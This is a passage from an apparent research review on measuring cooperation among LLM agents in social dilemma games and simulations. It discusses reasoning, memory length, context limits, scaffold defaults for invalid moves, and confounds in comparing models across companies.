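Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every pair, but some pairs are more closely matched than others. Li and Shirado assume, without testing it, that the models in each pair share training data and algorithms because they were released close together. Anthropic's pair is the closest match, since it is one model with reasoning switched on or off, and it shows by far the smallest fall in the public goods game. The larger falls in the other pairs may partly reflect other differences in training. Reasoning may also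 affect Claude less than other models, and Li and Shirado did find a large fall when they made GPT-4o itself reason in steps.

Cooperation differed about as much between companies as between paired models. Claude with extended thinking contributed in 93 of 100 public goods games, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning contributed in 23. Anyone who compared only these two models would have concluded that reasoning increases cooperation.

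The results for punishment were less consistent. In one game, the model sees a player take points from another and can pay to punish the taker. GPT-4o did so 98% of the time and o1 59%. But DeepSeek's and Anthropic's models punished less with reasoning in some games and more in others.

Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 agents together in groups of four for ten rounds. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell from about 58% to below 50% as the GPT-4o agents contributed less over time, though the o1 agents contributed somewhat more. The o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents in the same group, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. As in Emergence World's mixed town, an agent's behaviour depended partly on the agents around it.

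### Newer models and a different prompt

By 2026, most models that answered without reasoning had also stopped cooperating in one-shot games, at least in CoopEval. Tewolde and colleagues tested the four standard games described earlier and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B almost always defected. Gemini 3 Flash did so whether its reasoning was on or off. The exception was GPT-4o, an older model, which cooperated about half the time, though only about 20% of the time in the public goods game. The researchers speculate that companies now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models, which would make the other models behave like them.

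Another possible explanation is CoopEval's prompt, which tells each agent to maximise its own points. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma or public goods game, an agent does that by defecting. The newer models may therefore have defected because they followed the instruction well, whatever norms they had learned. GPT-4o may have cooperated because it failed to follow the instruction. In some cases, it worked out which option always earned more points, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

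GPT-4o contributed in 96% of Li and Shirado's public goods games but in only about 20% of CoopEval's. In both games, a contributor got back half a point for each point given, so the incentive was the same. But CoopEval used groups of three instead of four, told the model to maximise its points and asked it to reason step by step. The resulting drop is about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and o1 in Li and Shirado's comparison, so a ranking of models by cooperation may change with the prompt.

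### When calculation favours cooperation

Early evidence from GovSim, the fishing simulation described in the first section, suggested that more capable models cooperate more. Piatti and colleagues reported in 2024 that only the largest and most powerful models ever sustained the shared resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. Curvo and colleagues later found a similar advantage for large models. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) still uses the simulation.

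Capability probably helps in GovSim because overfishing soon destroys the agents' own income. Even a selfish agent has a reason to hold back if it can work out the safe amount and persuade the others to limit their catch too. In a one-shot public goods game, the same foresight leads a selfish agent to contribute nothing.

CoopEval is a cleaner example because it kept the models the same and changed the rules. In one version, agents design and vote on a mediator, a published plan that plays for anyone who delegates to it. A good plan cooperates if everyone has delegated and defects otherwise, so even a selfish player does best by delegating. Tewolde and colleagues rescaled earnings so that 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. With a mediator, Claude earned 0.86, Gemini 0.87 with reasoning and 0.85 without, and GPT-5.2 0.76. Qwen3-30B earned 0.58 and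 GPT-4o only 0.24, because both often failed to delegate to the chosen plan. The newer models were the least cooperative without a mediator, but with one, their ability helped them reach the cooperative outcome.

The order changed again when agents switched partners each round and could see one another's records. In the simpler version of this game, Qwen3-30B earned the most, at 0.40, and Gemini without reasoning earned the least, at 0.20. The direction of any relationship between capability and cooperation therefore depends on the rules, and a correlation found in one game may not hold in another.

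### Altruists who starve

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) presents a fishing simulation in which agents have to infer from experience how their effort affects their payoffs. Ten villagers share a lake that holds up to 300 fish. Each day, a villager chooses how hard to fish, decides whether to punish a neighbour, revises its personal strategy, and proposes and votes on a policy for the community. It must also eat a fixed amount of fish, and dies if its balance falls below zero.

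The researchers tested seven models in populations that were all altruistic, all selfish, or half of each. An altruist might start with the strategy "Preserve the lake for future generations", and a selfish villager with "Take as much as you can before others do". The researchers ran each combination of model and population ten times in a poor lake, where fish breed slowly, and ten times in a rich one. A run lasted up to 50 rounds but ended early if the lake collapsed or a villager starved.

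Gupta and colleagues analysed survival time with a two-way analysis of variance, which divides the variation in the results into parts linked to the model, the share of altruists and particular combinations of the two. The remainder, calculated here from the other figures, is variation between runs with the same set-up.

| Source of variation in survival time | Poor lake | Rich lake |
|---|---|---|
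| Model | 6% (p = 0.031) | 28% (p < 0.001) |
| Share of altruists | 2% (p = 0.106) | 2% (p = 0.030) |
| Combination of model and share | 11% (p = 0.012) | 4% (p = 0.449) |
| Runs with the same set-up | About 80% | About 65% |

In the rich lake, the choice of model mattered far more than the intentions researchers gave the agents. In the poor lake, the effect of those intentions depended on the model. Altruistic societies of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o outlasted selfish ones, while societies of smaller models collapsed early either way. Most of the variation in both lakes was between runs with identical set-ups, so one run per model would not have reliably shown how the models differ.

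In the rich lake, smaller models often survived longer when their agents started out selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved. A worked example shows how this can happen. After each day's catch, the number of fish grows by

growth = r × R × (1 − R/300)

where R is the number left in the lake and r is 0.6 in the rich lake. Growth peaks at 45 fish a day, when 150 are left. Suppose that each villager needs three fish a day and starts with ten in store. Ten altruists who catch two each lose one a day from their stores and starve on the eleventh day, with more than 280 fish still in the lake. Ten selfish villagers who catch four each add one a day to their stores, and the lake settles at 240 fish.

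The altruists in this example would count as a failed society in the survival figures, and the selfish villagers as a successful one. The altruists meant to be generous but misjudged how much they needed to eat, so an observer might wrongly conclude that their model had learned a bad norm. The well-meaning fishers in the first section made the opposite mistake and looked greedy.

Some larger models also fished too cautiously. Societies of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds in the rich lake whatever their starting intentions, and their catches stayed low. DeepSeek-R1's agents cautiously raised their target effort late in the simulation and often reached the 50-round limit. Gupta and colleagues interpret the difference as a more conservative or altruistic bias in Claude and GPT-4o. But agents that fail to notice the lake can support a larger catch would behave in much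 the same way.

### When ability, training and company vary together

Models from the same company often share training text, assistant training and safety rules. Gupta and colleagues found signs of this in the norms their agents held at the end of each run. They measured how similar the agents' norms were to one another and how closely each agent's norm matched the group's. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored similarly on both measures despite their difference in size, and so did the Llama models. The evidence is limited because only two companies had more than one model in the study, but it fits the idea that a company's training shapes norms separately from ability.

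Four of the eight models in Yadav and colleagues' study come from OpenAI and average 28% of the ideal output, while the other four average 55%. Google's more capable Pro far outperformed Flash, but OpenAI's more capable o3 did worse than o3-mini. The overall correlation of 0.16 between capability and cooperation combines these opposite patterns with the differences between companies.

A simple equation shows how this can mislead. Suppose that a society's output depends on its model's ability A and on some feature T of its training, such as how strongly the company trained it to help others:

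output = aA + bT + chance

A researcher who relates output to ability alone will estimate, on average, a slope of a + bd, where d is the change in T per unit of A across the chosen models. If the abler models have less training in helpfulness, bd is negative and can cancel a real benefit of ability. If they have more, ability can appear to matter when it has no effect. A larger sample would narrow the interval around the correlation but would not remove this bias.

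Comparing models only within each company would remove some of the confounding from differences in training, though models from one company can still be trained differently. In the eight-model study, Anthropic and DeepSeek have one model each and would drop out. That would leave two models from Google and four from OpenAI, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

Correlations across models are still useful for prediction. Someone choosing a model for a team of agents can use its past results on a very similar task without knowing what caused them. It is much harder to attribute a difference between models to the culture in their training text. A weak correlation between ability and cooperation doesn't support that conclusion, because the ability score may not measure the skill the task needs, and a strong correlation doesn't rule it out, because culture and ability may vary together across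 companies.

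## Changing memory or reasoning inside one model

Within-model experiments keep the weights fixed and change, for example, how many past rounds agents can see or whether the prompt asks them to reason in writing. This removes the differences in developer and training that complicate correlations across models.

Such experiments show how much memory or reasoning can change a model's social behavior without any change in training. This helps in judging a gap between two companies' models. If longer memory alone can lower one model's cooperation by 70 points, a 50-point gap between two models with different amounts of usable memory is weak evidence of a difference in culture.

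### Seven models and nine history lengths

Liu and colleagues varied agents' memory in the four standard games described in the first section. They used seven models whose weights anyone can download: Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout-17B from Meta, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI, Gemma-3-12B from Google, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and Mistral-7B. Each society had two or three agents running the same model. Before each choice, an agent saw the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds as a list of moves and payoffs. The researchers prompted it to maximise its total payoff over the long run and to reason briefly in writing before choosing.

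The researchers ran every combination of model, game and history length three times, for a total of 756 runs of up to 500 rounds each. They measured the cooperation rate, the share of all choices that were cooperative.

In most cases, agents cooperated much more when they could see two past rounds than when they could see none. In the public goods game, six of the seven models contributed less than 12% of the time without any history, while Mistral contributed 66% of the time. An agent that cannot see past rounds cannot reward a generous partner or respond to a selfish one.

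Longer histories, by contrast, reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 model-game pairs, a pattern that Liu and colleagues call the "memory curse". When the history grew from two rounds to 80, cooperation in those 18 pairs fell by a median of about 39 percentage points. The largest fall was GPT-OSS-120B's in the trust game, from 92.7% to 7.3%, and the smallest was Mistral's in the same game, from 37.8% to 34.8%. All but three of the falls exceeded 20 points, so small changes don't account for the pattern.

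Liu and colleagues call the other ten pairs "immune", meaning that cooperation stayed at 95% or more whatever the history length. The label is slightly generous, because it leaves out the shortest histories and because Qwen's cooperation in the trust game fell to 90% with ten visible rounds. A pair may also count as immune only because its agents had no defections to respond to. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma once it had any history. Qwen's societies in the public goods game are better evidence of resilience, because they contributed 97% to 99% of the time despite occasional defections in the record. In one run, a Qwen agent responded to a free-rider by contributing again, explaining that this would signal that cooperation was possible.

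### Two models that look alike with two rounds of memory

The table gives the cooperation rates of GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral-7B in the public goods game, which show how much a comparison between models can depend on history length.

| Visible rounds | GPT-OSS-120B | Mistral-7B | Mistral's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 65.6% | 65.6 |
| 1 | 72.5% | 100.0% | 27.5 |
| 2 | 75.4% | 74.9% | −0.5 |
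| 3 | 77.0% | 71.0% | −6.0 |
| 5 | 50.4% | 64.6% | 14.2 |
| 10 | 23.1% | 60.1% | 37.0 |
| 20 | 13.1% | 55.3% | 42.2 |
| 40 | 7.3% | 55.1% | 47.8 |
| 80 | 4.0% | 50.3% | 46.3 |

The models are equally cooperative with two visible rounds but 46 points apart with 80. A researcher who used only 80 might look for the cause of the gap in the different texts that OpenAI and the French company Mistral used for training. Mistral leads with one visible round, GPT-OSS leads slightly with three, and Mistral leads again from five onwards. The six-point difference at three rounds is larger than the scatter between runs (standard deviations of 2.5 and 0.6 points). The difference at five rounds is less certain, because GPT-OSS's three runs had a standard deviation of 11.5 points.

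The comparison becomes less reliable if the two models have different amounts of usable memory. If GPT-OSS could remember two rounds and Mistral 80, GPT-OSS would look more cooperative, with a cooperation rate of 75% against Mistral's 50%. With 80 rounds for GPT-OSS and two for Mistral, the rates would be 4% for GPT-OSS and 75% for Mistral.

Since both models had the same history length in each row of the table, history length alone cannot be the whole cause of the gap at 80 rounds. If M is Mistral's cooperation rate and G is GPT-OSS's, then

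gap(80) − gap(2) = [M(80) − M(2)] − [G(80) − G(2)]

Using the table's figures, this is −24.6 − (−71.4), or 46.8 points. The extra 78 rounds lowered cooperation in both societies, but by almost three times as much in the GPT-OSS society. Either the models respond differently to the same history, or small differences in early play gave them different histories.

Three runs per setting is also a small sample. GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller model in the same family, cooperated 5.2% of the time with 80 visible rounds, with little variation between runs. When Liu and colleagues reran that setting for another comparison, it cooperated 21.2% of the time, with a standard deviation of 22 points. A difference of that size would narrow but not close the gap between GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral.

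### Replacing the record without shortening it

A longer history lengthens the prompt and adds more past defections to it. To separate these two effects, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds in the trust game but replaced all except the agents' latest rounds with invented ones in which both players had cooperated. The table compares this with ordinary histories of two and 80 rounds.

| Model | Two real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented cooperative rounds and two real ones |
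|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 6.9% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0% | 2.2% | 87.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 84.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 45.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 36.3% |

All five models cooperated more with the invented record than with a genuine one of the same length, so length cannot explain the collapse at 80 rounds. They also cooperated more than agents that saw only the two real rounds. A long memory can therefore support cooperation if the remembered rounds were cooperative. The benefit faded as the researchers restored more real rounds. When 40 of the 80 rounds were real, cooperation fell back to 11.6% for Llama-4-Scout and 10.6% for Gemma.

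However, the invented rounds both hid old defections and gave each agent strong evidence that its partner was trustworthy, so the experiment doesn't show that deleting the defections would have been enough.

A second version, in the traveler's dilemma, comes closer to isolating the effect of defections. Its invented history mixed the highest and lowest claims in roughly the proportions of real play, instead of using only high claims. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3.1% of the time after the mixed history and 41.8% after the purely cooperative one, while Mistral cooperated 28.8% and 52.4% of the time. Gemma hardly changed, at 94.5% and 99.0%. The two Llama models stayed at about 100% after both histories, but they had almost always made the highest claim in ordinary play too, so their mixed histories contained few low claims if those histories followed each model's own play.

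The invented trust-game record also changed how the models ranked. With 80 real rounds, Mistral's societies were by far the most cooperative and Llama-4-Scout's the least. With 78 invented rounds, Llama-4-Scout came second and Mistral fourth. The invented records were the same length and had nearly the same content for every model, yet cooperation still ranged from 36% to 97%, so the models probably respond differently to the same events.

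### Partners with unequal memories

Liu and colleagues also had two agents running on the same model play a trust game together, one that saw two rounds and one that saw 80. The agent with the longer memory cooperated less in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. With Llama-4-Scout, for example, the short-memory agent cooperated 32.3% of the time and the long-memory agent 4.2%.

The two players in this game have different payoffs, and the short-memory agent was always player 1, so memory and role changed together. The difference in roles probably doesn't explain the result, since player 1 is the one who gains by defecting against a cooperator, but switching the roles would show whether it does.

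An agent's behaviour also depended on its partner's memory. Gemma agents that could see two past rounds cooperated about 51% of the time with one another and 38% of the time with a long-memory partner, although their own model and history length were the same in both cases. In a town where all agents run on the same model, some may have much longer records than others because they have met more people or lived longer, and a few agents with long memories could change how everyone behaves.

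The effect of replacing short-memory agents with long-memory ones can depend on the model. In three-player public goods games among GPT-OSS-20B agents, replacing one agent lowered cooperation from 47% to 28%, and replacing two lowered it to 16%. Among Llama-4-Scout agents, the same changes raised cooperation from 83% to 89% and 90%, and it fell only when all three agents had long memories. The Llama-4-Scout results don't fit Liu and colleagues' description of distrust spreading through these groups.

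### Removing the written reasoning

In another version of the experiment, agents were prompted to output only their move, without explanation. The table shows how cooperation changed between 2 and 80 visible rounds, with and without written reasoning. It includes some of the largest effects and the main exceptions.

| Model and game | With written reasoning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 50.8% → 6.9% | 100% → 100% |
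| Gemma-3-12B, traveler's dilemma | 70.3% → 35.3% | 100% → 100% |
| Mistral-7B, public goods game | 74.9% → 50.3% | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods game | 75.4% → 4.0% | 79.6% → 9.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% → 20.6% | 96.8% → 25.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 92.7% → 7.3% | 90.6% → 1.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, public goods game | 74.0% → 53.0% | 0% → 0% |

In the most striking result, Llama-3.3-70B agents with the same weights, playing the same game with 80 visible rounds, always cooperated when they answered directly and almost never did when they reasoned first. Liu and colleagues highlight this result in a comparison that includes, for each model, only the game in which reasoning did the most harm. In the other three games, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time with or without reasoning.

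Across all 28 pairs, mean cooperation with written reasoning fell from 77% at two rounds to 50% at 80. Without reasoning, it fell from 75% to 60%, a little over half as much. At 80 rounds, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17 pairs, equal in seven and lower in four. The clearest exception was Gemma's public goods societies, where agents contributed about half the time with reasoning and never without it.

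Removing the reasoning also changes how GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral compare in the public goods game. With a two-round history, the two no longer match and Mistral leads by 20 points. With an 80-round history, it leads by 91. The models therefore appeared similar only because they had a two-round history and were asked to write out their reasoning.

GPT-OSS-20B shows that cooperation can collapse even when nobody asks the agents to reason. Without the request, it still fell between two and 80 rounds in all four games. But OpenAI built the GPT-OSS models to reason before they answer, at a low, medium or high setting, and *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, gives medium as the default. A prompt that forbids explanations may stop such a model from showing its reasoning without stopping the reasoning itself. In *BiasTrace* (2026), which tested for social bias, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 86 tokens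 of reasoning at the medium setting and 24 at the low one, where many answers had none. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

Hidden reasoning can't explain every such fall, though. Llama-4-Scout has no built-in reasoning stage, and its cooperation in the trust game still fell from 43% to 10% without written reasoning. The record of past moves seems to influence some models directly.

The no-reasoning results at three visible rounds look wrong, because several models behaved much as they did with reasoning. Gemma never contributed to the public good at any other history length, but at three rounds it contributed 79% of the time, close to its 71% with reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B dropped from 100% to 61% in the trust game at three rounds and returned to 100% at five. The researchers may have used the wrong prompt for those runs, so the comparisons above exclude those runs.

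Liu and colleagues also counted words in the agents' reasoning. When GPT-OSS-20B's record grew from two rounds to 80, its words about cooperation fell from 36 per thousand to 15, and its words about risk and betrayal also fell slightly. The longer record seems to have reduced talk of mutual benefit without adding talk of danger. But agents in a society that has stopped cooperating have less cooperation to write about, so the collapse may have caused the change in vocabulary rather than the other way around.

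These results fit the lower contributions that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found among reasoning models, without the differences in training that complicated that comparison. But changing the reasoning setting also changes the model's mathematical ability. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that GPT-OSS-120B solved 50% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition at the low reasoning setting and 93% at the high one.

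More reasoning can make cooperation more or less common, depending on the partner. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told agents in a prisoner's dilemma how similar their partner was to them and ran Google's Gemini at four reasoning settings. At the highest setting, Gemini always defected when the similarity was below 50% and always cooperated when it was above. A payoff calculation leads to the same choices if a similar partner is likely to choose the same way.

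### A hundred agents with very short memories

Memory can have a large effect even when agents remember only a few encounters. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on a square plane, where they played the prisoner's dilemma with nearby agents. Agents could move towards or away from one another, and both gains and losses were larger at close range. Each agent saw between zero and three of its most recent encounters with each neighbour.

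Without memory, the agents cooperated 90% of the time and gathered in large clusters. When they remembered one encounter per neighbour, they cooperated 26% of the time, and clusters kept forming and breaking up. Cooperation fell to 14% with two remembered encounters and 8% with three, by which point the agents had scattered. These percentages are averages over ten runs at each setting.

Liu and colleagues' agents usually cooperated least when they had no history, which seems to contradict this result. But Hishiki and colleagues always showed agents their neighbours' current strategies, so even an agent with "zero" memory knew who was cooperating at that moment. Liu and colleagues' agents did not have this information.

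The effect of memory also depended on the personalities in the prompt, which gave each agent random scores for five traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism. When the researchers left these out, in three runs per setting, cooperation fell only from 96% with no memory to 51% when agents remembered three encounters. They suggest that less agreeable or more anxious characters defect early, and that long memories then prolong the resulting distrust. If so, a model will look less forgiving in a simulation with varied personalities than in one with identical agents.

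Hishiki and colleagues also ran the simulation on Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model from the same company, and found that longer memory increased cooperation. With no memory, Gemma's agents cooperated about 28% of the time, compared with 90% for Gemini's. With three remembered encounters, Gemma's agents cooperated more than Gemini's. The researchers suggest that Gemini's heavier assistant training makes it more cautious after a bad experience, but they did not test this explanation, and the models also differ in size.

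### How much of its memory a model can use

Eighty rounds of moves and payoffs take up a few thousand tokens at most, far less than current models accept, so the collapse that Liu and colleagues found probably had little to do with running out of context. A simulated town that runs for weeks produces much more text, and there the difference between how much context a model accepts and how much it can use effectively starts to matter.

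The model GLM-4.6 accepts up to 198,000 tokens. When *LongBench Pro* (2026) gave it inputs of nearly 190,000 tokens, its output became unstable and its scores dropped sharply, so the benchmark's main tests cut its input at 120,000. An experimenter who relied on the advertised limit could fill the prompt with a simulated town's history and then mistake the unstable output for a breakdown of social order.

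Where a fact sits in the prompt can matter as much as the total length. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) placed facts at different depths in long texts and asked models to find them or draw conclusions from them. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 found the facts almost perfectly at every depth. GPT-5-mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% when the fact was exactly halfway through. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy at drawing conclusions fell to nearly 50% in the middle of the text and recovered towards the end. This is one way agents could lose track of the quota agreement in the first section's example.

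Instructions also affected this kind of memory. When the prompt warned against making things up, GPT-5-mini failed systematically on facts in the middle and later parts of the text once the text filled more than 60% of the model's capacity. A scaffold that tells agents to rely only on what they know could therefore weaken one model's memory more than another's.

Models also differed in *SagaScale* (2026), which tested them on whole novels. Most models that accept a million tokens answered fewer questions correctly about longer books, but Gemini 2.5 Pro kept its accuracy. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) suggests that longer input can reduce performance even when a model finds the information it needs. These results don't conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that the content of the record mattered most, because their histories were short and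 they measured willingness to cooperate, which has no correct answer.

Longer histories aren't always harmful. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) let models explore simulated environments and compared longer and shorter histories within each model, controlling for the difficulty of the environment. History length had no detectable relationship with o3's score (a correlation of 0.01) and a weak positive one with Qwen's (0.20). However, the histories were modest in size, averaging less than 2% of the text the model accepts for both Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the result is weak evidence about nearly full prompts.

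### How a scaffold gives agents different pasts

A long simulation can't fit every event in the prompt, so the scaffold may drop the oldest text, search for relevant memories or ask the model to write a summary. With any of these methods, two societies that have lived through the same events can remember different ones.

Truncation, or dropping the oldest text, can affect models differently even when they all have the same limit. Models split text into tokens differently, which is why *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) measured its inputs in characters. Models also differ in how much they write. Suppose ten agents each send one message per round and the prompt has room for 8,000 tokens of messages. Agents whose model writes 40 tokens per message would see the last 20 rounds, while agents whose model writes 160 would see only the last five. In the public goods game, increasing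 the visible history from five rounds to 20 cut GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation from 50% to 13%, so a model could seem more forgiving because it is wordier.

The retrieval formula used in Smallville, described in the first section, selects memories by adding scores for recency, importance and relevance. Suppose the three scores have equal weight, and an agent last recalled an agreement about fishing 30 days, or 720 hours, ago. The agreement's recency score is 0.995 to the power of 720, or about 0.03, and suppose its relevance is 0.5. A model that rates its importance at 8 out of 10, or 0.78 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1, gives it a total of 1.31. A model that rates its importance at 4 gives it 0.86. A trivial event from the past hour, with a recency of 1, a rescaled importance of 0 and a relevance of 0.1, scores 1.10. If there is room for only one memory, agents on the first model recall the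 agreement and agents on the second recall the trivial event.

*SagaScale* tested models on questions about novels. When a novel fitted in the prompt, models scored an average of 10.9 points higher with the full text than with passages from a simple search, and 4.4 points higher than with a search they directed themselves. The self-directed search lost the least accuracy as books grew longer. Questions about novels are only a rough guide to social memory, but agents in a simulated town who search their memories will probably miss some of what they would know from the full record.

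When memory is stored as summaries, the model selects what goes into them. If a neighbour kept to the quota on 27 days of a month and broke it on three, one model might write that the neighbour is mostly reliable and another that the neighbour cheats. The invented histories in the trust game suggest that such choices could have large effects, but Liu and colleagues leave summaries, retrieval and selective forgetting to future work, so the effect of summaries remains a prediction.

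Some scaffolds also let the agent decide when to condense its notes, which requires it to judge how full its prompt is. *Context Language Models* (2026) asked three models to estimate the length of their own prompts. Their estimates of long prompts were often poor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low, and GPT-5.4 came closest. Telling the models how many tokens they had used helped. Without that count, an agent that guesses too low may lose its earliest memories before it has summarised them.

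The same stated history length can give agents different amounts to read. In Liu and colleagues' games, three visible rounds are three rounds in total. In Hishiki and colleagues' simulation, an agent that remembered three encounters with each neighbour would have 51 entries to read if it had 17 neighbours, but six if it had two. Agents with more neighbours get longer prompts, so memory is partly a result of social behaviour as well as a cause of it.

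### Could training text still be responsible?

If every condition uses the same weights, differences in training text can't explain differences between conditions. Training text may still affect how the model responds to each condition. Models learn from stories of revenge, advice about whom to trust and textbook accounts of repeated games. A long record of betrayals may lower cooperation only because the model has learned from such writing that people stop trusting those who betray them. The effect of memory would then depend on inherited culture, and the two would not be rival explanations.

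Some of the agents' reasoning fits this view. In the traveler's dilemma, a Llama-4-Scout agent that could see 80 past rounds gave "tit for tat" as a reason to keep making the highest claim. The model must have learned this term, the standard name for copying a partner's last move, from text. But an agent's stated reason may not be what caused its choice, and a model can use a strategy's name without habitually following the strategy.

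The experiments count against the simplest cultural explanation, that each model has a settled level of generosity. GPT-OSS-120B contributed 75% of the time with two visible rounds and 4% with 80, with the same training in both cases. A cultural explanation has to concern how a model responds to events, such as how many betrayals it takes before its agents give up on a partner. Researchers could test that claim more easily, by showing several models an identical record of betrayals and comparing their next moves. The trust-game experiment with 78 invented rounds comes close to this test, but those rounds contained only cooperation. The models still differed by as much as 61 points, though that difference could also reflect ability.

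Ability is a poor explanation for the effect of reasoning on Llama-3.3-70B. The prompt asked its agents to maximise their long-run total, and with 80 visible rounds they averaged 10 points per round in the trust game without written reasoning but only 4.7 with it. Better calculation should not have roughly halved their score. A request to reason may lead the model to imitate the textbook analysis of a single round, which ends in defection. That would be an influence of training text, but of how people write about games more than how they treat one another. Or, as Liu and colleagues suggest, the reasoning may simply list past defections and make retaliation seem the natural next step.

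In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning, and it then cooperated far more at 80 rounds. This is evidence that training text can change how a model responds to a long record. Because such training changes the weights as well as the behaviour, researchers have to show that the new text did not also change the model's ability.

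## Separating inability from unwillingness

An agent that never helps its neighbours may be unwilling to help, or it may be trying and failing. The society's record often looks the same in both cases. In the office simulation of Yadav and colleagues, agents exchange pieces of information to complete tasks, and they can fail by accident in several ways. An answer must begin with "Combined result:" and then list all four required pieces by their exact names, so an agent that collects everything but forgets the opening words may earn nothing. A piece addressed to "Agent 3" instead of "agent_3" may never arrive. Agents can also misread the rules. Senders keep a copy of each piece they send, but an agent that thinks it loses the piece will withhold information needlessly.

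A cooperation rate doesn't distinguish agents that were unable to cooperate from agents that were unwilling. To tell them apart, researchers need a record of what the agents tried to do, and experiments in which part of the task is done for them.

### What happens to an unreadable reply

A simulation has to continue after a reply it can't use, so every scaffold needs a rule for handling one. Many scaffolds ask the model again. The poker simulator in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) allows up to 60 attempts. If the reply is readable but the move is illegal, the simulator doesn't ask again but calls if that is legal and otherwise folds, so an agent that attempted an illegal raise looks more cautious in the data. The prisoner's dilemma in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) allows ten attempts and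 then records a default move, labelled "GREEN". Formatting errors there were much more common in the first round, when a default can also affect the most later moves.

Other programs skip the turn. *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark that uses a bomb-defusal game, replaces an unreadable action with "do_nothing" and reports the error to the agent on its next turn. The wording of that message mattered, because models told to produce a valid action tended to repeat the old one instead of looking at how the game had changed. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), a simulation of moral evolution, cancels an action that fails its final check and records the failure in the agent's history.

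In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026), agents revise numerical estimates over several turns. If an agent's requests keep failing, the program carries forward its last estimate, which makes a malfunctioning agent look unwilling to revise. *M3-BENCH* (2026), which scores agents' social behaviour, gives a whole episode zero if its actions are missing or invalid, so it scores formatting errors as bad social behaviour.

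A small invented example shows how much the default can matter. Two models play a prisoner's dilemma, and half of each model's readable replies are cooperative. Model A's replies are readable 98% of the time and model B's 70%. If the program records every unreadable reply as cooperation, A's cooperation rate is 51% and B's is 65%. If it records them as defection, A's rate is 49% and B's is 35%. B is the more cooperative model under one default and the less cooperative under the other, with exactly the same replies. In general,

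recorded cooperation = v × c + (1 − v) × d

where v is the valid-action rate, c is the share of readable replies that cooperate, and d is 1 if the default is to cooperate and 0 if it is to defect. Switching the default therefore moves the result by 1 − v, which is 2 points for A and 30 for B.

Repeating the prompt doesn't always remove the distortion. Suppose that B chooses to cooperate half the time, and that its replies are readable 90% of the time when it chooses to cooperate but only 50% of the time when it chooses to defect, perhaps because it explains defections at length and then breaks the required format. Its valid-action rate is still 70%. If the program repeats the prompt until a reply is readable, and B makes a new choice each time, the recorded cooperation rate will be 0.45 / 0.70, or 64%.

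In a repeated game, a defection recorded by default can also provoke a real one from a partner, so deleting the default moves afterwards does not recover the game that the agents would have played. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) marks a whole run as contaminated after a single unreadable reply. A less drastic safeguard is to log the raw reply, the requested move and every retry, as the poker simulator does. Researchers can then report v for each model and rerun the society with the opposite default.

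### How often agents make invalid moves

The largest recent set of measurements comes from a 2025 contest at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. *MINDGAMES* (2026) analyses 944 submitted agents that played four games, first on an open ladder and then in a final stage. The table shows the share of games with at least one recorded error.

| Game | Open ladder | Final stage | What the program does with an invalid move |
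|---|---|---|---|
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 0% | Records it as cooperation |
| Colonel Blotto (dividing troops between battlefields) | 16.5% | 8.5% | Allows one retry, then declares a loss |
| Codenames (giving one-word clues) | 85.4% | 38.6% | Ends the game after an illegal clue |
| Secret Mafia (hidden roles, voting and killing) | 77.9% | 50.3% | Removes a player after two invalid votes in a row; silently corrects some night actions |

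These rates are per game, which can make agents look less reliable than they are. If a game has 30 moves and each has a 2% chance of being invalid, about 45% of games will contain an invalid move. In a long social simulation, most runs can therefore contain an invalid action even when nearly all actions are valid.

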